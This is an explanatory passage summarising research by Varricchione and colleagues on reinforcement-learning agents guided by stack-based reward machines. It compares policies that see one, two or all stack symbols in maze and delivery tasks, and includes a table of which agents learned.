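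In Varricchione and colleagues' maze task, the agent has to find a treasure and then return by the same route. The machine has four states and adds each step's direction to the stack. Ignoring walls, there are 1,365 possible stacks for routes of up to five steps, about 1.4 million for up to ten and about 1.5 trillion for up to 20. A 1-policy distinguishes only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. This is enough because the top symbol always shows which step to retrace next. The maze doesn't meet the condition of equal values either, since a longer way back has a lower discounted value.

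Varricchione and colleagues trained six agents on mazes of three sizes. Each episode had limits on steps and computing time. The table shows which agents learned to complete the task.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, 1-policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stack, full policy | Yes | No | No |
| Stack, 1-policy with counterfactual updates | Yes | Timed out | Timed out |
| Stack, full policy with counterfactual updates | Yes | Timed out | Timed out |
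| Counting automaton | Yes | No | No |
| Counting automaton with counterfactual updates | No | No | No |

Counterfactual updates, which usually speed up learning, made it impossible in the larger mazes. At each step, the agent made an update for every machine state and every stack it had seen in training. The number of stacks grew so large that episodes ran out of time. Giving the agent a 1-policy didn't solve this.

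The counting automaton stored the route as a number in base 4, so the step at position *i* could require adding a multiple of 4^*i*. Each transition can add only a fixed amount, so the number of additions grew exponentially with the length of the route. This made even the monitor too slow, although the number itself would fit in two bits per step.

A different encoding could make the arithmetic faster but wouldn't remove the configurations. Varricchione and colleagues show that when a sequence of zeros and ones must be followed by its reverse, any counting automaton needs a separate configuration for each possible sequence, just as a flat machine needs a separate state.

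Seeing more of the stack can help if the agent can learn from it. In a delivery task, the stack listed the types of place to visit, such as a shopping mall or a clothing store, and the grid could have several of each. An agent that knows the next two types can choose a mall close to a clothing store. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent with a 1-policy, which sees only the top symbol, learned to make eight deliveries, but the agents that saw the top two symbols or the whole stack did not. When Varricchione and colleagues used a hierarchical method instead, the agent that saw two symbols learned fastest.

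They also trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. Agents that saw only the top one or two stack symbols eventually completed the longer task, provided they used counterfactual updates or the hierarchical method. A table indexed by the whole stack would have had no trained entries for lists of more than four deliveries.

In other tasks the agent needs the whole list from the start. Varricchione and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to clean a sequence of rooms, each of which requires different supplies from a storage room. An agent that sees the whole list can collect everything in one trip, but if it sees only the next room, it may have to return to the storage room before each one.
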